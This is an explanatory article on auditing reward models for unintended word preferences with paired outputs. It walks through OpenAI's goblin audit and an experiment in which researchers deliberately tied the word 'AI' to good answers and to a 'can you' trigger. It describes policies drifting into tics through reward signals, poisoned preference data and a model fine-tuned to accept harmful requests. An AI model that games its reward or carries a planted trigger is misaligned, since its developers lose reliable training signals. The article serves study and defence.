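# Auditing a reward model for unintended word preferences with paired outputs

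## What a word preference is and how paired outputs reveal it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which is meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of response that score highly. The reward model learns how to score from examples of human choices rather than from written rules, and from the same examples it can learn to give higher scores to long answers, bold type or particular words.

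A reward model has a word preference when it systematically scores responses higher or lower because they contain a given word or phrase. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a prominent case in which the company's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's researchers traced the habit to a reward that scored such metaphors highly.

An auditor can't easily tell how much a single word affected the reward, because the reward covers the whole response. A response that mentions goblins will usually also differ from one that doesn't in tone, length and content. Auditors therefore compare two responses to the same prompt, one with the word and one without, and average the difference in reward over many such pairs.

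### Tokens and words

Language models and reward models process text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a program called a tokenizer. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models and reported vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens for those built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. These vocabularies include whole words, fragments of words in many languages, bits of computer code, emoji and blank space. A common word usually has its own token, but the tokenizer may have to represent a rarer word with several fragments.

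Conversely, one word can have several alternative tokens. These tokenizers treat a string at the start of a word differently from the same string inside a word, so "love" with a leading space and "love" without one are separate entries, as are "Love" and "LOVE". The reward model can score each of them differently. Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and scored every token as the answer. A model with 3 billion parameters gave "LOVE" 3.250, "Love" 2.672 and "love" 2.281, and the scores for "Love" and "love" were the same with or without a leading space. In a smaller model from the same developer, the two lower-case versions scored 4.344 and 4.312, and "LOVE" scored 4.562. In the first model, "LOVE" scored nearly a full point higher than "love". That gap is about 0.6 of the standard deviation of the model's scores across the vocabulary, which is large for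 a change in capitalization alone.

An audit has to define what counts as the word. A case-insensitive search for the string "goblin" will also match "Goblins" and "goblin-like". If the audit scores single tokens instead, it gets a separate score for each spelling and cannot score a word as a unit when the vocabulary contains only pieces of it.

### How a reward model learns its scores

Most reward models learn from pairwise choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual procedure. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers started with a language model they had already fine-tuned on written demonstrations. They removed its final layer, which turns the network's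 internal state into probabilities for the next token, and trained the network to output one number instead.

The link between that number and the labelers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that a labeler picks response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ to prompt $x$ is

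$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network so as to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

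in which $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen response has a clear lead (0.31 for a lead of one point) and large when it trails (1.31 for a deficit of one point).

Each training example records which response won but not why, which *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) identifies as a basic limitation of the method. If the better answers in a dataset happen to contain a certain word more often than the worse ones, the reward model can lower its loss by raising the reward for that word, and nothing in the labels discourages this.

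The finished reward model then supplies the training signal for the policy $\pi$. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's rollouts, which are responses sampled from the policy during training. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers add the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. A reward model may have a word preference even if the penalty keeps that preference from changing the policy.

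### Why the two responses must answer the same prompt

Only differences in reward enter the Bradley-Terry loss, and both terms of each difference belong to the same prompt. Suppose someone adds to every score an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, say +10 for a request for a story and −3 for a request for a database query. For every pair,

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

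The constant cancels, so the loss does not change. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The optimal policy is the same because adding $c(x)$ raises the objective $J$ above by the average of $c$ over the prompts, which does not depend on the policy. The InstructGPT researchers used this freedom to shift their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average, but a single shift for the whole model does not determine the reward levels of individual prompts.

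Pooling scores across prompts can mislead a word audit. In an invented example with two prompts, a request for a fantasy story receives one response with "goblin", which scores 6.0, and one without, which scores 6.2. A request to repair a database query receives one response, also without the word, which scores −2.0. Pooled, the response with "goblin" averages 6.0 and those without it average 2.1, so the word appears to earn a bonus of 3.9 points. But on the story prompt, the only one that allows a comparison, the response with "goblin" scores 0.2 lower. The apparent bonus comes entirely from the story prompt's overall score level, which training did not determine.

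The levels can still hold some information about which prompts drew good answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest raw scores and checked how helpful human annotators had rated them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the kept responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33 across six open reward models, against 2.83 for a random selection. When they subtracted each prompt's typical score before selecting, the average fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the models were trained on absolute ratings, which constrain the levels. The other three were trained on pairwise choices, and their averages also fell, even though their training loss doesn't guarantee that scores for different prompts share a scale. Comparing paired outputs for the same prompt avoids relying on a shared scale.

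### Natural pairs, edited pairs and one-token responses

Using the same prompt for both responses removes the constant $c(x)$, but the responses can still differ in other ways. Audits vary in how they handle those differences.

A natural pair consists of two responses sampled for the same prompt, only one of which happens to contain the word. OpenAI used this design in its goblin audit, comparing outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The two responses share a prompt and, if they come from the same version of the policy, the process that generated them, but anything else can differ. Responses that contain the word may also be funnier, longer or more often correct, and the reward difference includes the effects of those traits. The advantage of natural pairs is that they consist of text the policy actually produces,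 which is what the reward model will score in training.

An edited pair consists of a response and a copy changed only to add, remove or replace the word. The strictest version swaps only one token, but this often produces broken grammar or nonsense, so auditors commonly ask a language model to make the change. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a model rewrite each sampled response twice, once with the feature under test and once without it, with instructions to alter as little as possible. This design aims to hold the prompt and the rest of the wording fixed, but how well it does so depends on the rewriter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can introduce off-target changes, meaning any difference within the pair other than the word itself.

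Hahm and colleagues used a looser version of the edited pair. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write two responses together, one neutral and one that used the word "AI" frequently but matched the first in helpfulness, safety and length. The two have similar content, but the second repeats "AI" and changes its sentences to fit the word in. The difference in reward measures the effect of using "AI" throughout a response, and a single occurrence might have a much smaller effect.

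Christian and colleagues used one-token responses, in which the token is the entire answer. Because the prompt is fixed and there is no surrounding text, off-target changes cannot occur. The score shows how the reward model rates "love" as an answer to one question, but it may reveal little about how the model rates a paragraph with "love" in its third sentence. The design also has no matching response without the word, since an empty response is a strange thing to score. Each token's score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of the other tokens.

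The design of an audit can reverse the sign of its result. Hahm and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward, an open reward model they had not used in training, on the matched responses just described. It gave those with "AI" an average of 3.18 and those without it 7.70. They then scored responses sampled from a policy that they had deliberately trained to write good answers with "AI" in them and poor answers without. The responses with the word averaged −6.34 and the rest −37.4. These two averages are over all prompts, so they also reflect differences between prompts, but the main cause is clearly that this policy's responses with "AI" tended to be better. Natural pairs drawn from the same policy would have had the same problem. An auditor who looked only at sampled responses would have reported that the model strongly prefers "AI", even though it scores responses with the word lower when content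 is held roughly equal.

### Uplift, win rate and positive-uplift share

Once the pairs exist, the basic measure is the uplift: the reward of the response with the word minus the reward of its partner, averaged over $n$ pairs,

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{with}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{without}})\Big].$$

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the response with the word scores higher. When the pairs come from several datasets, the positive-uplift share is the share of datasets with an average uplift above zero.

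They can point in different directions. The scores below are invented: nine pairs for some word, three from each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Pair | Reward with the word | Reward without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | +3.0 |
| Stories | 2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Stories | 3 | 6.3 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| Advice | 4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | +1.1 |
| Advice | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
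| Advice | 6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Code | 7 | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Code | 8 | −2.3 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Code | 9 | −3.9 | −2.1 | −1.8 |

The differences sum to +1.5, so the uplift is 1.5/9, or about +0.17, which is a slight preference for the word. The response with the word wins in pairs 1, 4, 7 and 8, a win rate of 4/9 or 44 percent, which suggests a slight preference against it. The dataset averages are +0.8 for stories, +0.2 for advice and −0.5 for code. Two of the three are positive, so the positive-uplift share is 67 percent, and a reader who saw only that figure might think the preference was well established.

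Each measure discards some information. Uplift keeps the size of the differences, so it is sensitive to outliers. Without pair 1, it would be −0.19. The win rate ignores size, so a reward model that adds three points to a few responses and subtracts a fraction of a point from the rest appears biased against the word. The positive-uplift share discards the most, since a dataset with an uplift of +0.01 counts as much as one at +3. If pair 9 had come out at −4.8 instead of −1.8, the overall uplift would have turned negative, at −0.17, but the other two measures would not have changed.

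For the reward model that Hahm and colleagues trained on data from their own policy, matched responses with "AI" scored 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23, an uplift of 0.61, with a win rate of 76.9 percent over 1,000 prompts. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.61 corresponds to a labeler choosing the "AI" response about 65 percent of the time. OpenAI's goblin audit reported "positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets". That percentage counts datasets rather than pairs, so it measures something different from the 76.9 percent win rate and is compatible with either a tiny or a very large average uplift.

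Uplift also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which is arbitrary in practice. Across the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied, the average score of a one-token answer to the same question ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and the variance from under 0.001 to about 12. An uplift of 0.5 would be very large in one of these models and very small in another. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant changes its uplift but not its win rate or positive-uplift share, so it is useful to report at least one of those two measures alongside uplift.

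### When a preference counts as unintended

None of these measures can show that anything is wrong. If a prompt asks which animal hatches from spawn and loses its tail as it grows up, a response containing "frog" should score higher than one without it, and any decent reward model will show a large uplift. When OpenAI researchers searched training data for other creatures that the models overused, they classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. To call a preference unintended, an auditor needs a standard, independent of the reward model, for what the score should have been.

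One way to judge whether a word preference is unintended is to compare it with the developer's intent, as OpenAI did when it wrote that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards to creature metaphors. But intent is often vague about individual words. The reward was meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style, and an occasional goblin arguably fits that style. OpenAI objected to how often the creatures appeared and how far they spread.

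Token scores can also be compared with human judgment. Christian and colleagues compared theirs with data from a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they rank higher. But human judgments are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so a slight human preference against a word is weak evidence that its reward is a mistake.

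Wang and colleagues give the most exact definition, which uses a judge model, a strong language model that reads both responses and picks the better one. Let $R(A)$ be the uplift for a feature $A$, and let $J(A)$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response that has it, with ties counting as half. The feature is a bias of the reward model if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that it raises the reward but the judge more often picks the response without it. The "AI" preference meets both conditions. Its uplift was +0.61, and when GPT-4.1 judged pairs of responses that differed mainly in the keyword, it picked the one without it in 79.4 percent of cases, so $J$ is at most 0.21. The audit would miss a bias if the judge had the same word preference as the reward model.

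Whether a preference counts as unintended can also depend on the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, strongly favoured responses with lists when users asked for how-to guides but showed no such preference across a broad mixture of requests. Someone assembling a bookshelf probably wants numbered steps. A word can likewise deserve a higher reward in one dataset but not in another, so a finding that a preference is unintended holds only for the prompts on which the auditor tested it.

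## The goblin audit at OpenAI

After users and employees noticed the trained model talking about goblins, OpenAI's researchers looked for a reward that could explain it. OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026. A day earlier, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), *Wired* had reported that GPT-5.5, the company's newest model, had instructions never to talk about goblins.

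### The first count, after GPT-5.1

The investigation began in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

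OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and the percentages alone don't show whether it should have. A hypothetical rise from 2 to 5.5 mentions per 100,000 responses is also a 175 percent increase, but few users would ever see the word at that rate. Bogdanovici's *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists absolute rates first among the missing information. A before-and-after count also mixes changes in the model with changes in what users ask about.

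### Two thirds of the goblins in one personality

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase. Android Authority put the increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 at nearly 40-fold, but that figure does not appear in the text of OpenAI's post. The creatures typically appeared as metaphors. One user-reported line, reprinted by Mother Jones, was "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

A second internal analysis found that creature language was especially common in conversations with users who had selected ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. Choosing a personality set the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to undercut pretension through playful language. OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but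 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

Those two shares are enough to compare the rates. Let $T$ be the total number of responses and $G$ the total number of mentions. The ratio of mentions per Nerdy response to mentions per other response is

$$\frac{0.667\,G \,/\, 0.025\,T}{0.333\,G \,/\, 0.975\,T} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This ratio is calculated from OpenAI's rounded percentages, so the true value could be anywhere from 76 to 80. It counts every mention, so a response that mentions goblins five times counts five times.

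OpenAI took the concentration as evidence against a broad internet trend, which should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a reward was the cause. A system prompt that demands playful language would produce more mentions of goblins even in a model with no unusual tendency to use the word, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI acknowledged that the prompt partly explained the quirk. Its researchers suspected training because the word seemed to become more common with successive releases. They thought that training models to follow personality instructions might be amplifying the quirk.

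### Comparing outputs across reward signals

To test the suspicion, the researchers took outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning and, with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. They then looked at how the reward signals used in training had scored the two groups. The reward originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, consistently favouring the outputs with creature words.

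This kind of audit takes little extra work because reinforcement learning often produces the necessary comparisons anyway. For example, in a reinforcement learning experiment on coding problems in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. If a few of the responses to a task mention goblins and the rest don't, an auditor with access to the training records can compare their rewards without generating new text.

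These were natural pairs, not one-token edits, so the uplift includes the effect of anything else that tended to accompany the word. Comparing several reward signals helps a little, because other signals should also have favoured the responses with goblins if those were better answers. But if those responses were only more playful, the Nerdy reward would have favoured them whether or not it responded to the word itself, because OpenAI had designed it to reward playfulness.

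OpenAI claimed only that the outputs it compared belonged to the same task. Some retellings imply a closer match. Gizmodo's *the goblins came back to haunt us* describes a comparison with "otherwise similar answers", and the essay *the goblins are the paperclips* calls the outputs without creatures "equivalent alternatives".

OpenAI also didn't explain what kind of reward this was. It could have been a reward model trained on human choices, or a language model that graded responses against a written description of the Nerdy style. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention any. If it was a trained reward model, the preference might have come from the human choices in its training data; if it was a language model, the preference might have come from the grading instructions or the model's existing biases.

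### Testing the 76.2 percent

The only number that OpenAI published from the comparison is the positive-uplift share, 76.2 percent, which does not reveal how large the preference was.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not give. The smallest number that could produce 76.2 percent is 21 (16 out of 21), but larger numbers such as 42 and 63 also fit.

Suppose there were 21. If the reward had no preference, each dataset would be equally likely to show positive or negative uplift, like a fair coin. A sign test asks how often 21 such coins would land at least as unevenly as 16 to 5:

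$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{21}} \sum_{k=16}^{21} \binom{21}{k} = 2 \times \frac{27{,}896}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.027.$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so it also counts results equally lopsided against the word. Chance would produce such a split about once in 37 tries. With 42 datasets, 32 of them positive, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.0009. These values depend on an assumed number of datasets, and OpenAI published no significance test.

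The calculation treats the datasets as independent, which they probably weren't. The same reward signal scored all of them, related versions of the policy presumably wrote the outputs, and different datasets may contain similar tasks. If the 21 datasets were only as informative as eight independent ones, six of them positive, p would be 0.29, which is weak evidence.

OpenAI's researchers also examined several reward signals and reported the one that stood out, which could have happened by chance. If they had examined ten independent signals with no preference, the probability that at least one would show positive uplift in 16 or more of 21 datasets would be about one in eight. This is less of a worry than in a blind search, because the researchers had reason to suspect the personality training before they looked.

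Assuming the smallest dataset count, the 76.2 percent figure is fairly weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing alongside a separate analysis of ChatGPT traffic, which found goblins concentrated under the Nerdy prompt.

Several unreported details would help a reader judge the result:

- **The average uplift.** Without it, and without some idea of how widely the reward's scores varied, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the preference was large enough to matter in training.
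- **The number of pairs in each dataset.** An average over three pairs can easily have the wrong sign. The datasets without positive uplift (five of them, if there were 21) may reflect noise of this kind, or they may contain tasks on which the reward really did penalize goblins.
- **Confidence intervals.** These would separate datasets with clear uplift from datasets where it was barely above zero.
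- **Control words.** Suppose the researchers had run the same comparison on "shenanigans", which is playful but not a creature. If it too had shown positive uplift in about three quarters of datasets, the audit would have detected a preference for playful prose in general.

### Mentions without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward could explain why responses mentioned goblins more often under the Nerdy prompt. However, OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt was present, and mentions had also increased without it. To find out whether the habit was transferring to responses without the prompt, the researchers tracked how often sampled responses mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without it. OpenAI reported that the rate increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

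A habit can spread in this way and remain concentrated in one place. Suppose the rate under the Nerdy prompt rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, and the rate elsewhere rises from 0.01 percent to 0.03 percent. Both have tripled, and the first is still 100 times the second. This could happen if training raises the log-odds of a word by the same amount $\delta$ in every context. The word's odds then grow by the factor $e^{\delta}$ everywhere, and for a rare word the odds and the probability are almost equal. OpenAI did not report testing this explanation.

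OpenAI wrote that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The cautious wording is appropriate, because another reward, or goblins elsewhere in the training data, could have caused both rates to rise together. A more decisive test would be to train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and check whether goblins still became more common in ordinary conversations.

An outside experiment shows that such transfer is possible but far from automatic. To build a dataset, Zhao and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 user requests along with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to mention goblins in every answer. They kept only the responses that mentioned goblins and set aside 1,000 prompts for testing. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining responses.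 They used the same examples for every copy but changed the system prompt.

How far the goblin habit spread depended heavily on the system prompt used in training. When the researchers trained a model under the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, its goblin rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than its average rate under other prompts. The habit spread more when they trained under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of responses under the training prompt and 39.4 percent under the others, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 60.1 and 50.5 percent.

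Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model presents when it has no special instructions. They propose that training which changes this persona changes behaviour everywhere, while training under a very different persona has mostly local effects. To measure each prompt's distance from the default, they averaged the model's internal activations under the prompt and compared the result with the average under no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering goblins and three other behaviours, the trained behaviour tended to spread less when the prompt was farther from the default. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

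This may not contradict OpenAI's explanation that a goblin habit taught under a nerdy persona spread beyond it. Zhao and colleagues measured differences in percentage points, whereas OpenAI compared relative growth. A goblin rate of 0.4 percent outside the training prompt is negligible beside 60 percent, but it could still be many times the rate before training. The training methods also differed, because OpenAI's models were learning from rewards at that stage, while Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on examples that all contained the word.

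### The feedback loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI's account includes a second way the habit could spread. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. Once the Nerdy reward had made goblins more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts could end up in the supervised fine-tuning data. A model trained on them would mention goblins more often, and its outputs could be used in the next round of training data. The habit would then no longer depend on the original reward, because fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate its examples.

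OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". This confirms that the data contained the examples the loop needed, but not how much of the increase the loop caused. OpenAI didn't report how many examples it found or where they came from. Bogdanovici makes a similar complaint, asking how much of the effect came from each of the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the contaminated fine-tuning data.

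Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why the loop might matter. They taught models to mention goblins in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under one of three other prompts, and compared the results with those from each stage alone.

| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the second-stage prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only (no system prompt) | 40.2% | 46.4% |
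| Second stage only (one specific prompt) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Models given only the second stage of training mentioned goblins almost exclusively under that stage's prompt. When the first stage came before it, the second stage raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. Goblin training under one prompt therefore affected other prompts much more when the model already mentioned goblins in ordinary conversation. If OpenAI's fine-tuning data had put goblins into ordinary conversations, later rewards under the Nerdy prompt could have had a similar effect. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used small models, no reinforcement learning and far more goblins than any real dataset would contain.

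While searching the fine-tuning data, OpenAI also found other creature words that it classed as tics, such as "raccoon" and "pigeon". The published figure of 76.2 percent covers only "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI didn't report the uplift for the other words, so it isn't clear whether the Nerdy reward favoured them too or they spread some other way.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest sign that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI never offered that setting with this model, yet goblins and gremlins were more common in its responses than in GPT-5.4's, even with Nerdy responses excluded. Its training had begun before the researchers identified the cause, so both the reward and the fine-tuning data may have contributed. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked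 GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

### The remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The earlier percentages imply that total goblin mentions would have dropped by about 66 percent if every Nerdy user had moved to another setting and the goblin rate there had stayed the same. Removing the Nerdy prompt, under which the model mentioned goblins most, would have been enough to cause this drop without any change to the model.

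For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. These measures address both the original incentive and the feedback loop, but they came too late for GPT-5.5. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the ban appears twice in base instructions of more than 3,500 words. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, who inferred that, because such prompts are usually as short as possible, GPT-5.5 would mention goblins a lot without the ban.

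An instruction of this kind suppresses a habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, for users who want it to mention the creatures again. Suppression can also be incomplete. In a study of a different behaviour, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, then gave it a system prompt that told it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100 percent to 26.2 percent, whereas the model without this training accepted none.

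The same researchers tested a way to keep a habit from spreading during training. While training models to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added a KL penalty that discouraged changes to the models' responses without a system prompt. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 50.5 to 6.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and the rate under the training prompt did not fall. This might help a developer who wanted a whimsical Nerdy personality and a sober default, but it would not change the word preference in the reward.

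OpenAI's post gives no count for a model trained from the start without either the goblin-favouring reward or the unfiltered data, so it cannot show whether the lasting remedies worked. GPT-5.6 would be an obvious model to check if its training began after the changes. OpenAI released it in July 2026, according to 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026).

### Outside tests and criticism

Some people outside OpenAI looked for goblins in its models before the company published its explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten responses to each question. When the tester asked for a creature beginning with G, without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times and the other four models never did. When asked what they would like to discuss in fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned a goblin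 in one response, and the later models never did. The tester took this as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had produced the goblins, and leaned towards explaining them by a state that coding personas sometimes elicited.

The tests were too small to support that conclusion. If one response in 100 mentioned goblins, ten responses would contain none about 90 percent of the time. The prompts also asked about creatures directly, whereas the habit was to bring creatures into answers about something else. The same page quotes a statement from Arena, a site that collects people's comparisons of chatbots and had far more responses to search. Arena confirmed the pattern in its own traffic and noted that it had not told GPT-5.5 to avoid gremlins. This is independent evidence that the habit existed, but it doesn't show the cause.

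The writer Scott Alexander, also quoted there, guessed that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. OpenAI's audit supports the general idea that a reward amplified a stylistic trick, but it doesn't establish whether raters were involved or why the Nerdy reward came to favour goblins over other ways of being playful.

Other critics were more concerned with what the episode implied about OpenAI than with the diagnosis. Mother Jones objected that the company was pushing for lighter regulation while admitting it was still learning how its models worked. *the goblins are the paperclips* dismisses the fix as a polite request to the model. That is fair for GPT-5.5 but ignores the changes to the reward and the training data.

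That essay makes a better point about detection. OpenAI caught this habit because it involved a single noun that anyone could notice and a text search could find. A reward that slightly favoured a certain way of framing uncertain answers, or a certain number of tool calls, would leave no such word to find. The goblin audit could also test only the words that somebody had thought to look up, and "goblin" was on the original list because a safety researcher had seen it a few times and asked about it.

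## How preference data creates a word preference: the "AI" keyword experiment

OpenAI never explained why its Nerdy reward came to favour goblins. A reward model can come to prefer a word if the better answers in its training data happen to contain that word more often. Hahm and colleagues created this pattern deliberately by training a language model to use the word "AI" mainly in its good answers. They then had a judge rank the answers by quality and trained a reward model on the rankings.

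### Tying the word to quality

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate two kinds of example answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. For the first kind, the researchers instructed it to be extremely accurate and safe and to use "AI" in every sentence after the first. For the second, they instructed it to order the user to do something harmful, without any warning.

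To model a hidden vulnerability, they also taught the policy to mention "AI" mainly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you". The policy mentioned "AI" in 42.4 percent of responses to prompts with that phrase and 11.8 percent of responses to other prompts.

To build the preference data, Hahm and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each training pair used the top-ranked response as the chosen one and the bottom-ranked response as the rejected one. To check GPT-4.1's rankings, the researchers had 20 people recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific each pick the best and worst of four responses to 50 prompts. Seven of these 1,000 judgments were unusable because the annotator had picked the same response as both best and worst.

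| Chosen response | Rejected response | GPT-4.1 as judge (5,120 prompts) | Human judges (993 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "AI" | Without "AI" | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Without "AI" | With "AI" | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| With "AI" | With "AI" | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Without "AI" | Without "AI" | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When only one response in a pair contained "AI", that response won 99.7 percent of the time with GPT-4.1 as judge and 96.5 percent with human judges. Individual judgments were much noisier, and the human annotator and GPT-4.1 chose the same favourite in only 54 percent of cases.

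When the content was similar, GPT-4.1 usually picked the response without "AI", so a preference for the word did not cause this imbalance. A judge can therefore disfavor a word and still produce a dataset in which the response containing it is almost always chosen.

### The paired audit of the reward model

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings did favour "AI". The paired audit used 1,000 prompts that were not in the preference data. In each pair of matched responses from GPT-4.1-mini, one used "AI" throughout. The uplift from using "AI" was 0.61, about a third of the standard deviation of the scores (1.68).

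That is much less than the preference data alone might suggest. Imagine a reward model that could see only whether a response contained "AI". Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the best bonus for the word would be the logarithm of the odds that it wins,

$$\ln\frac{41.21}{0.12} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}.$$

The real reward model could also use the harmfulness of many rejected responses, which explained most of the choices better than the word did. When it scored responses sampled from the policy, those with "AI" averaged 6.57 and the rest −1.91, a gap of 8.48 points. This gap pools different prompts, and the matched responses came from a different writer, so it is not strictly comparable to the gap between matched responses. Still, attributing all 8.48 points to the word would overstate its effect roughly fourteenfold.

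### The implicit reward in DPO

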